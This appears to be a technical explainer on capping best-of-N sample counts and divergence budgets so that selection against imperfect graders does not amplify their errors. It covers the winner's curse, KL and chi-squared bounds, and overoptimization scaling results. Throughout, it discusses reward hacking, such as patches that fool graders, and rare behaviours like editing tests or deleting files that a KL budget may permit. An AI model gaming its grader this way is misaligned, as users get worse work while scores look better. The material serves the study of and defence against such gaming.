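# Limiting how hard a language model's outputs are optimized: sample counts and divergence budgets

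## What the two limits are and why they are set

A language model draws each answer at random, so the quality of its answers to the same prompt can vary between runs. Developers often run the model several times and keep the best result. If a program picks the winner, it ranks the candidates by a score that only approximates what the user wants. The more candidates it ranks, the more likely it is to find one that scores well for the wrong reason. Two limits reduce this risk. One caps the number of candidates the program may choose from, and the other caps how far the chosen outputs, as a population, may differ from what the model would ordinarily produce.

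### Several patches for one bug

Some coding tools already choose among several attempts at the same task. In late 2025 the code editor Cursor added a judge that compares the finished solutions of several AI agents and picks the best one. OpenAI's *Codex CLI features*, a guide to the company's coding agent, describes an option for "best-of-N runs" that makes up to four attempts at a task.

Suppose a developer asks such an assistant to fix a bug. The assistant drafts eight patches, a grader scores each one, and the assistant submits the highest-scoring patch. The model that drafts the patches, together with its prompt and sampling settings, is the *reference policy*. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that turns situations into actions. Changing the prompt or raising the sampling temperature creates a new reference policy, even if the model's weights stay the same.

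The *proxy score* is the number the grader assigns. It might be the share of tests that a patch passes, a grade from a second language model acting as judge, or the output of a *reward model*, which learns from human comparisons to predict which of two outputs people would prefer. *True quality* is what the developer wants, which here is a patch that fixes the bug, breaks nothing else and leaves code that colleagues find acceptable. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction between a proxy that a computer can calculate and a true reward that is often hidden. *Best-of-N* draws N independent candidates from the reference policy and returns the one with the highest proxy score. Here N is eight.

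The gap between proxy score and true quality can be wide in coding. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation group METR asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches without telling them who or what had written each one. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the benchmark's automated tests. That figure is adjusted for inconsistency in the maintainers' judgments. METR also included human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them, so even expert judgment is a noisy measure of true quality.

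Some of the rejected patches failed to fix the issue or broke other code, while others were just badly written. Cursor's judge checks whether each solution is correct but does not specifically weigh code size, style or architecture. The models in METR's sample date from 2024 and 2025 and had one attempt each with no feedback, so newer models may do better. But with only one attempt each, nobody had picked these patches from a larger batch by score, so the gap existed before selection could widen it.

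Later work traces best-of-N to two papers from OpenAI. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used it to test metrics. Each metric picked the best of up to 2,048 summaries, and people then judged the quality of the picks. The researchers called the method inefficient but liked that it was simple and depended only on how a metric ranks the candidates, so rescaling the scores changes nothing. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, used it to answer questions. Their system browsed the web, wrote 4, 16 or 64 answers, and returned the one that a reward model ranked highest. This required more computing per question but no further training, and people preferred the largest model's best-of-64 answers to its single answers 68% of the time.

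At N = 1, the user gets whatever the reference policy produces. As N rises, the returned outputs concentrate on whatever scores highest, including outputs the reference policy would hardly ever produce without selection. *Optimization pressure* is how strongly selection shifts outputs from what is typical of the reference policy towards what scores highly. *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment* (Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting trade-off, in which a small N leaves little to gain but a large N can amplify the score's errors.

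### The winner's curse

Those errors do not average out, because selection favours them. The standard illustration is an auction for something worth the same to every bidder, such as the right to drill for oil in one spot. Each bidder estimates the value, some too high and some too low, and the highest bid wins. Arbuzov (2026) points out in *Decision System Engineering* that the winner is the bidder with the largest error. Economists call this the *winner's curse*. If one bidder has a perfect estimate and nine have ordinary ones, the perfect bidder wins only when all nine err low, about once in 500 auctions.

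Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that a decision-maker who picks the option with the highest estimate will be disappointed on average, even when every estimate is unbiased. If three options are all truly worth zero and each measurement has random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest measurement averages 0.85. With ten options it averages 1.54, and with a hundred, 2.51.

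Selection can inflate a measurement even when there is only one candidate. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyzes a system that tries one change to itself and keeps the change if it measures as an improvement. Suppose the change actually makes the system worse by an amount e, and the measurement has unbiased random error, also of size e. The system usually measures a loss and drops the change. When it keeps the change, the measurement is too high by about 1.53e on average, so a real loss of e looks like a gain of about 0.53e.

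Candidates for a real task differ in true quality as well as in scoring error, so selecting the highest score favors both higher quality and upward error. Arbuzov calls the share of the scores' variance that comes from true quality their *reliability*. If reliability is one half and the scores have a standard deviation of 1, the top-scoring candidate out of ten has, on average, a score 1.54 above the mean and a true quality 0.77 above it. With a hundred candidates, these figures rise to 2.51 and 1.25. The gap between score and true quality grows from 0.77 to 1.25, but the user is still better off with a hundred draws than with ten.

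The winner's curse alone therefore does not justify the limits. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) show that if the score is true quality plus independent, bell-shaped noise, true quality keeps rising with the score, only more slowly, so extra draws help less than the score suggests but do no harm. True quality did fall in their experiments, which they attribute mostly to the reward model's errors on extreme answers. Their example is a reward model trained on answers among which the longer ones were always better. Selection then favours answers far longer than any in the training data, where extra length still raises the score but no longer improves quality.

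### A scorer that one output in 100 fools

In a small invented example of this second kind of error, one output in 100 gets the top score, 1, but has a true quality of 0. For the other 99, the score equals the true quality, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

If any of the N candidates is a fooling output, it wins. The chance that none of them is comes to 0.99^N. When the batch is clean, the winner is the best of N evenly spread values, which averages N/(N+1). So

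expected true quality under best-of-N = 0.99^N × N/(N+1).

| N | Chance that a fooling output wins | Average proxy score of the winner | Expected true quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.505 | 0.495 |
| 4 | 3.9% | 0.808 | 0.768 |
| 9 | 8.6% | 0.909 | 0.822 |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.918 | 0.822 |
| 16 | 14.9% | 0.950 | 0.801 |
| 64 | 47.4% | 0.992 | 0.518 |
| 256 | 92.4% | 0.9997 | 0.076 |

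The first few draws help a lot because they mostly replace mediocre honest outputs with good ones. Later draws improve the best honest output very little, but each carries the same 1% risk. Going from nine draws to ten raises the average best honest output from 0.900 to 0.909, a gain of one part in 99, and cuts the chance of a clean batch by one part in 100. These two changes cancel exactly, so nine and ten draws tie for the best result. With 64 draws the user is barely better off than with one, and with 256 the user is far worse off.

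The proxy score keeps rising throughout, though more and more slowly, so someone who watched only that column would have no reason to stop at 10.

How good would the scorer have to be to make large N safe? With quality spread evenly like this, the best N is about one divided by the square root of the fooling rate. A scorer that only one output in 10,000 fools is a hundred times harder to fool, and it supports about 100 draws in place of 10. Better scorers do buy more selection, just less of it than one might hope. (Real scorers also err by degrees, and their errors vary from prompt to prompt, so none of these numbers should be carried over to an actual system.)

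### The two limits

The *cap on N* is the easier limit to state and enforce. An output can be selected only if it is among the N samples, so any given kind of output is selected at most N times as often as it would appear in a single sample. With N capped at 4, outputs that the reference policy produces 1% of the time can make up at most 4% of what users receive, however highly they score. Whoever sets the cap doesn't need a list of the outputs that fool the grader, but does need reason to think they are rare under the reference policy. If 10% of samples fool the grader, a user receives one of them about a third of the time when N is 4.

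The *cap on distance* applies to the selected outputs as a whole. It sets an advance limit, called a *divergence budget*, on how far their distribution can be from the reference policy's. This distance is usually measured by KL divergence, an average expressed in nats. The cap is used because a scorer is reliable mainly on the sort of output it was trained on. Stiennon and colleagues used this argument when they trained a summarizing model by reinforcement learning. They subtracted a penalty from the reward in proportion to the model's divergence from its starting point, partly to keep its summaries from becoming too unlike those in the reward model's training data. Such a penalty is looser than a budget because a large enough gain in score can outweigh it.

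Under best-of-N the two limits overlap, because a cap on N also caps the KL divergence, which grows only with the logarithm of N. The divergence limit is therefore most useful where there is no N to count, as in reinforcement learning, or where a system selects by some rule other than taking the top scorer. A budget that suits one method may not suit another. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, who treat KL divergence as a resource, reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-N did.

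Both limits restrict good outputs as well as bad ones. If only one draft in 10,000 solves a hard problem, a model limited to 10 drafts will almost always fail to solve it.

### Saving money and limiting pressure

Many systems cap N because every candidate costs money. Nakano and colleagues chose their sample counts by comparing, for a given amount of computing per answer, larger models that drew fewer samples with smaller models that drew more. Their three main systems were among the combinations that gave the best quality for their compute: 4 answers from a model with 760 million parameters, 16 from one with 13 billion and 64 from one with 175 billion. They measured quality with a second reward model, trained on separate data. This gave some protection against errors specific to the reward model that picked the answers, but none against errors the two models shared. The Codex guide doesn't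 explain its ceiling of four attempts, but the reason is probably cost, since each attempt is another full run of the agent.

A cap of four samples limits optimization pressure whatever its purpose, but its purpose determines whether it should change when sampling gets cheaper. A cap set to save money should rise, and would be unnecessary if candidates were free. The right cap for limiting pressure depends on how the scorer errs and how often the reference policy produces outputs that score well because of those errors, and cheaper computing changes neither. In the one-in-100 example, the right N stays at 9 or 10 even if draws are free. If a team that had stopped at 16 to save money moved to 64 after a price cut, its average proxy score would rise from 0.950 to 0.992 while true quality fell from 0.801 to 0.518.

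A cost cap can apply to each request separately, since each request is billed separately, but a pressure cap has to count every candidate the final output was chosen from, across all rounds. If a tool makes four attempts at a patch per round, and the user retries until there have been sixteen rounds, keeping the top-scoring patch throughout, the result is best-of-64.

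## Measuring how far selection moves a model's outputs

Best-of-64 sampling moves outputs further from the reference policy than best-of-4 does. To set a divergence budget, a developer needs to quantify this shift, and the result depends on the measure used. KL divergence, chi-squared divergence and the largest density ratio all rise with the number of samples. They differ most in how they treat outputs that were very rare before selection, which are the outputs the limits are meant to keep rare.

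### Averages and maximums of one ratio

Let Q(y) be the probability that the reference policy produces output y, and P(y) the probability that the user receives y after selection. The *density ratio* P(y)/Q(y) is the factor by which selection multiplies the probability of y. *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, averages the logarithm of this ratio over the outputs that users receive:

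KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log[P(y)/Q(y)].

With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. *Chi-squared divergence* averages the ratio itself and subtracts 1, so that two identical distributions are at distance zero:

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ P(y)[P(y)/Q(y)] − 1.

A *density-ratio cap* of M involves no averaging. It requires P(y) ≤ M·Q(y) for every output.

Suppose half of a coding assistant's patches pass the tests, the grader records only pass or fail, and the program breaks ties at random. Under best-of-2 the user gets a failing patch only if both candidates fail, which happens a quarter of the time. Passing patches go from 50% to 75% of what users receive, a ratio of 1.5, and failing patches go from 50% to 25%, a ratio of 0.5. The KL divergence is 0.75 log 1.5 + 0.25 log 0.5, or 0.13 nats. The chi-squared divergence is 0.25, and the largest ratio is 1.5.

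All three belong to a family of divergences that the mathematician Alfréd Rényi introduced. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, show that members of the family never decrease as a parameter called the order rises. KL has order 1, log(1 + χ²) has order 2, and the logarithm of the largest ratio has order infinity, so

KL ≤ log(1 + χ²) ≤ log(largest ratio).

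A density-ratio cap of M therefore also keeps KL below log M and chi-squared below M − 1. The reverse does not hold, and a small KL divergence is compatible with an enormous ratio on some outputs. (The three quantities in the inequality are equal when every surviving output gets the same boost, as under a quantilizer, which picks at random from the top-scoring fraction.)

### From sample count to distance

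For best-of-N, all of these distances depend only on N, provided no two outputs tie on score. Let u be an output's score percentile, the share of the reference policy's outputs that score no higher. For a single reference sample, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The best of N candidates has a percentile below u only if all N do, which has probability u^N. Differentiating gives the winner's density, N·u^(N−1). Since the reference density is 1 everywhere, this is also the ratio of the winner's density to the reference density. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026) proves the same expression for individual outputs.

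With N = 16, the ratio is 16 at the top, 1 at about the 83rd percentile and 0.0005 at the median. Best-of-16 therefore makes outputs below about the 83rd percentile rarer, and outputs near the median almost never appear.

Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives the distances from this density. For KL, the average of log(N·u^(N−1)) is log N plus (N−1) times the average of log u. Among winners, log u averages −1/N, so

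KL = log N − (N−1)/N.

For chi-squared, the average ratio is the integral of N²·u^(2N−2) from 0 to 1, which is N²/(2N−1). Subtracting 1 leaves

χ² = (N−1)²/(2N−1).

The sample that best-of-N selects has an average percentile of N/(N+1), which is also the chance that it outscores one fresh sample from the reference policy. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) explains this with N+1 samples, N for best-of-N and one for the reference policy. Each sample is equally likely to have the highest score, so the highest is among the N best-of-N samples with probability N/(N+1).

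| N | KL (nats) | Chi-squared | Largest ratio | Win rate against one reference sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 2 | 66.7% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.29 | 4 | 80.0% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 7.26 | 16 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 31.3 | 64 | 98.5% |
| 256 | 4.55 | 127 | 256 | 99.6% |

Going from 4 samples to 256 multiplies the largest ratio by 64 and chi-squared by about 100, but KL by only 7. Once N is large, each doubling of N adds about 0.7 nats to the KL, so raising a KL budget from 4 nats to 5 permits nearly three times as many samples.

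The win rate here is by proxy score. A patch that fools the grader counts as a win.

### When outputs repeat

Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL formula is only an upper bound, though many papers, including those by Stiennon, Nakano, Gao and their colleagues, used it as if it were exact. For example, if the reference policy always gives the same answer, selection changes nothing and the KL divergence is 0 at every N, even when the formula gives a higher value.

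The pass-or-fail grader is a less extreme case. Best-of-N can at most raise the share of passing patches from one half to one, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 1.84 nats at N = 16 and keeps growing with N. Beirami and colleagues use the same arithmetic for a model with two equally likely outputs. They also tested Gemma 9B, a small Google model, on "What is the capital of France?", among other prompts. That question has few plausible answers, and the formula was already a loose upper bound at around 20 samples.

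How loose the formula gets depends on how probable single outputs are. If no output has probability above δ and every output has a different score, the formula overestimates the KL divergence by at most 2N(N−1)δ. With δ at one in a million and N = 64, that is 0.008 nats, which is negligible. Long outputs such as patches rarely repeat word for word, so the formula should be accurate for them if the grader's scores are fine-grained. Mroueh extends the upper bound on KL to scores with ties, under a condition that random tie-breaking satisfies.

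A developer who can read the reference policy's probabilities can do better than the formula on short answers. If ε is the probability that the reference policy gives to the output that best-of-N returned, then the average of

log[(1 − (1−ε)^N)/ε]

over many runs is also an upper bound on KL. It levels off near log(1/ε) once N is large enough for the same output to keep turning up. For outputs that almost never repeat it comes to log N, which is looser than the standard formula by nearly one nat, so it pays to use whichever bound is lower.

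The formula overstates how far best-of-N moves a model's outputs, so it is a conservative way to enforce a divergence budget. The same error makes best-of-N look worse than it is in comparisons that plot win rate against KL.

### What a limit promises about rare events

A cap on N limits every kind of output to N times its ordinary frequency. A kind of output with reference probability p can be selected only if it appears among the N candidates, which happens with probability 1 − (1−p)^N, at most N·p. If one patch in a million deletes the user's files, best-of-64 returns such a patch at most 64 times in a million.

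This bound requires only that the draws from the reference policy be independent. It holds however the grader works, even if an attacker wrote it. It also applies to average losses. If an output's loss to the user is never negative, the average loss after selection is at most N times the average loss before.

A KL budget gives no such protection. Take an event with reference probability 10^−12, and suppose some procedure moves 1% of all probability onto it while leaving the other outputs in their old proportions. The KL divergence is

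0.01 × log(0.01/10^−12) + 0.99 × log 0.99 = 0.230 − 0.010 = 0.22 nats.

This is about the same as the KL divergence of best-of-2, which is 0.19. The event has become ten billion times more likely, but KL divergence takes the logarithm of that factor, about 23, and weights it by the event's new probability, which is only 1%. The chi-squared divergence, by contrast, is about 100 million. A density-ratio cap of 2 would limit the event's probability to 2×10^−12.

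The table below sets each limit at the value for best-of-2 and shows the highest probability that an event could then reach.

| Limit | Event at 1 in 100 before selection | Event at 1 in a million | Event at 1 in a trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL of 0.193 nats | 11.9% | 2.1% | 0.88% |
| Chi-squared of 0.333 | 6.7% | 0.058% | 0.00006% |
| Density ratio of 2 | 2% | 0.0002% | 0.0000000002% |

These are worst cases over every procedure that respects the limit. Best-of-2 always stays within the bottom row. The problem arises when a developer computes 0.19 nats from N = 2 and then gives the same budget to reinforcement learning, which has no N and can use the budget in any way.

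A limit on KL divergence does restrict how often a model can produce outputs that are rare enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, searched for strings of tokens that a reward model would overrate. The best one they found had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chat model Llama 2. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. A single string of gibberish can be that improbable, but a kind of behaviour, such as deleting files or editing the tests, can take countless forms whose probabilities add up. Such behaviour may be rare enough to go unnoticed and still be reachable with a small KL divergence.

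A KL budget limits how far selection can move the average of a quantity that rarely takes extreme values. Suppose an output's score has bell-shaped or thinner tails under the reference policy. Mroueh shows that no procedure with a given KL from that policy can raise the average score by more than σ√(2·KL), where σ is the standard deviation if the scores are bell-shaped. For best-of-N with ten and a hundred samples, the bounds are 1.67 and 2.69 standard deviations. With bell-shaped scores, best-of-N raises the average by 1.54 and 2.51 standard deviations, which is close to the bounds. The same inequality limits how far the average of any other thin-tailed quantity, including true quality, can fall.

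### Scoring errors with heavy tails

The 0.22-nat example shows what a KL budget permits, but whether an optimizer would benefit from it depends on whether the score has a ceiling. With a score between 0 and 1, moving 1% of probability onto some exotic output raises the average by at most 0.01, and the optimizer can usually gain more by using its KL budget to make ordinary good outputs more likely. That 0.01 limit doesn't apply to scores with no ceiling.

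A distribution has a *heavy tail* if large values become rare more slowly than at any exponential rate. Kwa and colleagues split the proxy score into true quality plus an error. They prove that if the proxy score has a heavy upper tail under the reference policy, then for any target score and any KL divergence above zero, some policy reaches that score on average without exceeding that divergence.

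If a score exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1, raising the share of outputs that score above 1,000 to one in a thousand lifts the average score by about 1.5, with a divergence of 0.013 nats. Raising the share above a million to one in a million gives the same lift with a divergence of only 0.00003 nats. The higher the threshold, the less divergence the same gain requires. If the heavy tail comes from error rather than quality, average quality stays about the same because nearly all outputs are unchanged. The researchers call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

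The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under a KL penalty, the score and the divergence would more likely both grow large. They are more pessimistic about a fixed cap on KL (a divergence budget), where they expect little or no gain in true quality, though they argue this from a toy model.

They also prove that if error and quality are independent and both have light tails, and quality has no upper limit, then loosening a KL penalty raises true quality without bound. This can fail without independence. Suppose a grader is perfectly accurate on very good and very bad outputs, and unbiased but noisy on mediocre ones. If the noise is wide enough, the highest scores all go to overrated mediocre outputs, and harder selection keeps choosing them over very good ones.

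Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, built on models with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found no clear evidence of heavy-tailed scores. On 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model, the larger reward model's scores looked roughly bell-shaped. On random tokens, the smaller one's scores did too, but the larger one's were ambiguous. A search for overrated strings also found no extreme cases. These tests were published in 2024 and covered only two small models, so they are weak evidence about current graders. But if light tails are typical, heavy tails do not explain why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall. Kwa and colleagues suspect dependence instead, meaning that the features that inflate the score also make the output worse. Gao's example of a reward model that overrates length fits that explanation.

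El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) independently reached a similar conclusion about tails in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) dropped the assumption that quality and error are independent. When the two are jointly bell-shaped and quality varies more than error, selecting for high scores still raises quality, even if they are correlated. But Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which large errors occur mostly on poor outputs, and hard selection drives quality to its minimum rather than back to average.

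Another option is to limit a Rényi divergence of order above 1. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that this keeps the average score finite for a broad class of heavy tails, though that class excludes the 1/t³ example. Under best-of-N, the average score in that class grows no faster than a power of log N. These bounds limit how inflated the score can get, but they don't make it informative about true quality. Kwa and colleagues find that when error is independent and sufficiently heavy-tailed, keeping only outputs above an ever higher score threshold returns average true quality to the reference average.

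### The case for chi-squared

A density-ratio cap suits best-of-N, where choosing N sets the cap automatically. It is harder to impose on reinforcement learning, because a trainer would have to check every possible output. Chi-squared is an average, so a trainer can estimate it from samples, and it is still sensitive to large ratios. It also limits how far averages can move. If a quantity has finite variance under the reference policy, its average can move by at most √χ² times its standard deviation under that policy.

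Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, turn this into a guarantee about true quality. They assume only that proxy score and true quality have a positive correlation r on the reference policy's own outputs. Elsewhere the two may disagree completely. Then, measuring each gain in its own standard deviations under the reference policy,

gain in true quality ≥ (1/r) × [gain in proxy score − √((1−r²)·χ²)].

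The new policy must produce only outputs that the reference policy can also produce. A developer also has to know r, which requires some outputs labelled for true quality.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, call this guarantee weak against the worst proxy errors. They solve for the worst case over every true reward with the assumed correlation, which gives

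gain in true quality ≥ r × (gain in proxy score) − √(1−r²) × √(χ² − (gain in proxy score)²).

The penalty still depends on the chi-squared divergence. Both results apply to best-of-N with the scorer from the winner's-curse example, whose reliability of one half corresponds to r = 0.71. The last column of the table below assumes bell-shaped scores and independent error.

| N | Guaranteed gain, Laidlaw and colleagues | Guaranteed gain, Liu and colleagues | Gain if errors are independent |
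|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 1.09 |
| 16 | −0.20 | −0.19 | 1.25 |

Past about a dozen samples, neither bound can rule out that selection makes outputs worse than a single draw, because chi-squared grows in proportion to N while the score gain grows far more slowly. In the worst case, the errors are concentrated in the top-ranked outputs, which are the ones selection favors. The guaranteed and independent-error columns differ so much because the guarantee assumes nothing about the errors beyond a correlation.

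In experiments, the advantage of chi-squared over KL was smaller than the theory might suggest. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model against a small reward model and used a larger one as a stand-in for true quality. The starting model scored 16.37, and training with no penalty lowered this to 9.16. The best KL penalty reached 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94, but results with KL varied by 0.27 between runs, so the gap is within the noise. Results with chi-squared varied less. Chi-squared also did clearly better in a toy gridworld, while a version of the KL penalty did better in a pandemic simulator. Huang, Zhan and Xie (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, show that a KL penalty is too weak to prevent overoptimization when a model learns from a fixed set of human preferences, and that a chi-squared penalty provably reduces it.

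In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) use win rates, whereas earlier work, including the analysis behind a chi-squared selection algorithm, judged scorers by squared error and policies by average true reward. Squared error depends on the scale of the scores, which best-of-N ignores, and it isn't clear that a numerical true reward exists when people supply only comparisons between outputs. Under win rates, they find that well-tuned best-of-N is optimal. To measure distance, they favour the total probability a policy gives outputs in excess of M times their reference probabilities. If that excess is E, an event with reference probability p has probability at most M·p + E under the policy. This works like a density-ratio cap that allows some exceptions. In the 0.22-nat example with M = 2, the excess is almost exactly the 1% of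 probability that moved.

A more basic objection applies to limiting distance by any measure. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls KL control a last-resort hedge, because an optimizer kept close to the reference policy is still optimizing the wrong score. The paper recommends correcting the score instead. It notes that some large reinforcement-learning runs for reasoning have dropped the KL penalty and trained successfully. At least some of these runs used rewards from fixed rules, such as whether an answer is correct, which leave less room for error than a learned model of human taste. A developer whose grader is a reward model or a second language model therefore has less reason to drop the penalty.

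## What happens to quality as more samples are drawn

Drawing more samples moves the selected outputs further from the reference policy, but whether this helps or hurts users depends on the scorer. In many experiments, true quality rises with the number of samples, N, and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising. Researchers call the falling phase *overoptimization*. The *peak sample count* is the N at which true quality is highest. In other experiments true quality never falls, so a developer who wants to cap N needs to know why it falls in some cases and not others.

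### A reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements in 2022. Tracing a full curve of quality against the number of samples, N, takes far more judgments than people can affordably supply, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead of people. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels, then used the proxies to select among answers from a 1.2-billion-parameter GPT-3-style model. Because the gold model could score any answer, they could measure "true" quality at every N.

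For best-of-N, the results followed a simple curve. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference policy, then

gain in true quality = d(α − βd).

The constant α sets how fast quality rises at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimization then lowers it. Both depend on the proxy. The researchers chose this formula from runs of up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted a run of up to 60,000, or about 10 nats.

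The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Since KL grows only with the logarithm of N, the gain declines slowly as samples are added. If the peak is at 64 samples, the formula predicts about 70% of the maximum gain at 4 samples, 73% at 4,096, and none at around 900,000. In the one-in-100 example, by contrast, nearly all the gain was gone by 64 draws, because the outputs that fooled the grader were worthless and all scored at the very top. Gao's proxies seem to have become unreliable more gradually.

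Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality peaked later and at a higher level. More preference data also helped. The comparison of drafting models covered only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger model wrote better answers before selection and gained less from it, but quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both.

The fitted curve for reinforcement learning was d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls. The two methods look more alike when true quality is plotted against the proxy score instead of KL, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

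Gao and colleagues also tried adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning. At a given divergence, the penalty raised the proxy score the model could reach but not the gold score, which depended only on how far the model had moved. The penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping training early, which a divergence budget does directly. The researchers caution that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

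Quality also rises and then falls when a model is trained directly on preference pairs, with no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained summarizers with 1 billion to 6.9 billion parameters using three such methods, each at seven penalty strengths, and had GPT-4 judge the summaries. With weak penalties, most runs peaked after a quarter of the training data and then got worse. The smallest model began to decline almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline under one of the three methods. Gao's curve for reinforcement learning and a curve of the best-of-N form both fitted these results well, so the study gives no reason to prefer either formula.

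A gold model makes such curves practical to measure, but its errors are treated as true quality. If it scores long answers too highly, a proxy that learns the same bias looks accurate. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up leaves out any gap between the labels and what people want, so quality could peak earlier with real users.

### How many times quality can change direction

A rise followed by a fall is one of several possible shapes. Khalaf and colleagues set out to prove which ones can occur. Their theorem covers any selection method with a single adjustable setting, such as N, and has three conditions:

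- Raising the setting must favour higher-scoring outputs throughout, so that the ratio of an output's new probability to its old one always increases with its score.
- The rate at which an output's log-probability changes with the setting must also increase with its score.
- True quality must have a floor and a ceiling.

Best-of-N meets the first two conditions. At score percentile u, going from N₁ samples to a larger number N₂ multiplies the density by (N₂/N₁)·u^(N₂−N₁), which increases with u. As N grows, the log-density changes at the rate 1/N + log u, which also increases with u. By the theorem, true quality either moves in one direction as N grows or reverses exactly once. This gives four regimes, depending on whether higher-scoring outputs are truly better at the bottom of the ranking and whether they are truly better at the top.

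| Regime | True quality near the lowest scores | True quality near the highest scores | Effect of raising N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rises with score | Rises with score | Quality keeps rising |
| Reward hacking | Rises with score | Falls with score | Quality rises, then falls |
| Reward grokking | Falls with score | Rises with score | Quality falls, then rises |
| Immediate decline | Falls with score | Falls with score | Quality keeps falling |

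A developer who tries only small values of N cannot tell the third regime from the fourth. The second can also look like the fourth. If quality starts to fall at a low enough point in the ranking, it peaks at N = 1, the smallest possible value, and every extra sample lowers it. Khalaf and colleagues titled their theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", although it allows quality to rise indefinitely.

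The theorem is also too broad, because a floor and a ceiling on quality do not rule out a second turn. Suppose a grader ranks patches so that the bottom half all fail, the next 40% work, the next 9.9% fool the grader and fail, and the top 0.1% work. The chance that best-of-N returns a working patch is

1 − 0.999^N + 0.9^N − 0.5^N.

Quality rises from 40% with one sample to 61% with 3 samples, falls to 5% with 45, and rises again to 63% with 1,000.

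Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a version that holds. Let g(u) be the average true quality of outputs at score percentile u. As N grows, quality under best-of-N can change direction no more often than g does as u goes from 0 to 1. If g never falls, more samples never lower quality. If g rises and then falls, quality under best-of-N has at most one peak, and sampling can stop at the first extra sample that brings no gain. In the patch example, g rises, falls and rises again across the four bands, and the success rate also changes direction twice.

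An extra sample changes the result only if it outscores the best of the first N, whose percentile is usually near N/(N+1). It therefore helps if quality is still rising with score around that percentile, and hurts if quality is falling there. At N = 64 this is roughly the 98th percentile, so the 65th sample can reduce quality even when the scorer is excellent over most of its range.

As more samples are drawn, quality averaged over many prompts can switch between rising and falling more often than quality on any single prompt. If quality peaks after few samples on easy prompts and after many on hard ones, the average may have two peaks, and stopping at the first could lose most of the benefit on hard prompts.

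### Declines in small open models

In the first of two experiments, Khalaf and colleagues drew 60,000 responses to a single summarization prompt from an open 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and scored them with a reward model of the same size. They set true quality equal to this proxy score, except among the highest scores, where they made quality fall as the score rose. As N increased, true quality under best-of-N first rose and then fell, as expected.

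The researchers built this decline in, so it isn't evidence of how common such faults are, but it shows that quality can fall even when only a small part of the ranking is wrong. If the fault covers the top 5% of responses, best-of-14 returns one of them about half the time, and best-of-50 does 92% of the time. With about 50 or more samples, a softer selection rule tuned to the fault achieved 10% higher true quality than best-of-N.

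The second experiment followed Gao's design. The data held 12,600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, again from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, and a reward model trained on human preferences served as the gold model. Khalaf and colleagues trained proxies with only 44 million parameters on between 10,000 and 80,000 preference pairs, adding 25% label noise in some runs to imitate disagreement among human annotators. In some of the noisy runs, true quality peaked and then fell. Where a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, it was best to skip selection. Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune procedure finds the peak when labels for true quality are available.

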